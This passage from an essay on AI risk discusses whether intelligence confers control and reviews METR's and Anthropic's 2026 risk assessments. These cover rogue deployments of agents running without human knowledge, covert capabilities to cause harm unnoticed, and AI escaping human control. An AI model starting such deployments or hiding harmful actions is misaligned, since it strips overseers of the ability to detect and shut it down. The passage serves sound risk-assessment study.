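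A capable planner could adjust such a plan after each event, prepare several alternatives, or choose a plan that relies on fewer things outside its control. It could also wait until it had enough resources to survive some bad luck. These options take time or resources, so irreducible error matters most when an AI has to act early, from a weak position and with only one chance.

Carlsmith gives another reason superior intelligence might not lead to control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans didn't gain their power over other species just by being somewhat cleverer, and it isn't obvious whether individual intelligence or accumulated culture and technology explains more of that power. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape many aspects of the AIs they build. He therefore calls the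 comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". These points weaken the step from Ngo's first premise to his fourth, even if AI becomes much more intelligent than people.

### Capability limits in current risk assessments

Judgements about AI safety already rely heavily on limits to what AI can do. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk because their capabilities and deployment were too limited. METR (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

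METR came closer to testing for a decisive advantage early in 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down.

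A claim about decisive advantage needs evidence like this, about a particular ability in a particular contest. An average over hundreds of benchmarks could hardly provide it. However, the companies had some control over what METR published. They could leave the exercise without anyone being told and remove non-public information about themselves.

In October 2026, METR staff assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training less persuasive, and they didn't think the company's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,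 summarized the review as questioning Anthropic's method but affirming that the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and it rests entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although the company removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change before publication.

Critics of the risk arguments can fairly point to this verdict. If the main reason for thinking that current AI won't cause a catastrophe is that it isn't capable enough, then its limits matter a great deal, and it is a mistake to treat today's models as if they were already superintelligent. But METR relied on the limits of certain models on a certain date, which don't follow from the nature of intelligence and are different from the limits that Kelly, LeCun and Chollet describe.

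Such limits can disappear quickly. In its report on early 2026, METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also lists limitations of that case, including that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

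At the pace METR has measured, AI time horizons would grow eightfold in a year. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

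METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examines the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR had far more access to non-public data than for the October review. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.
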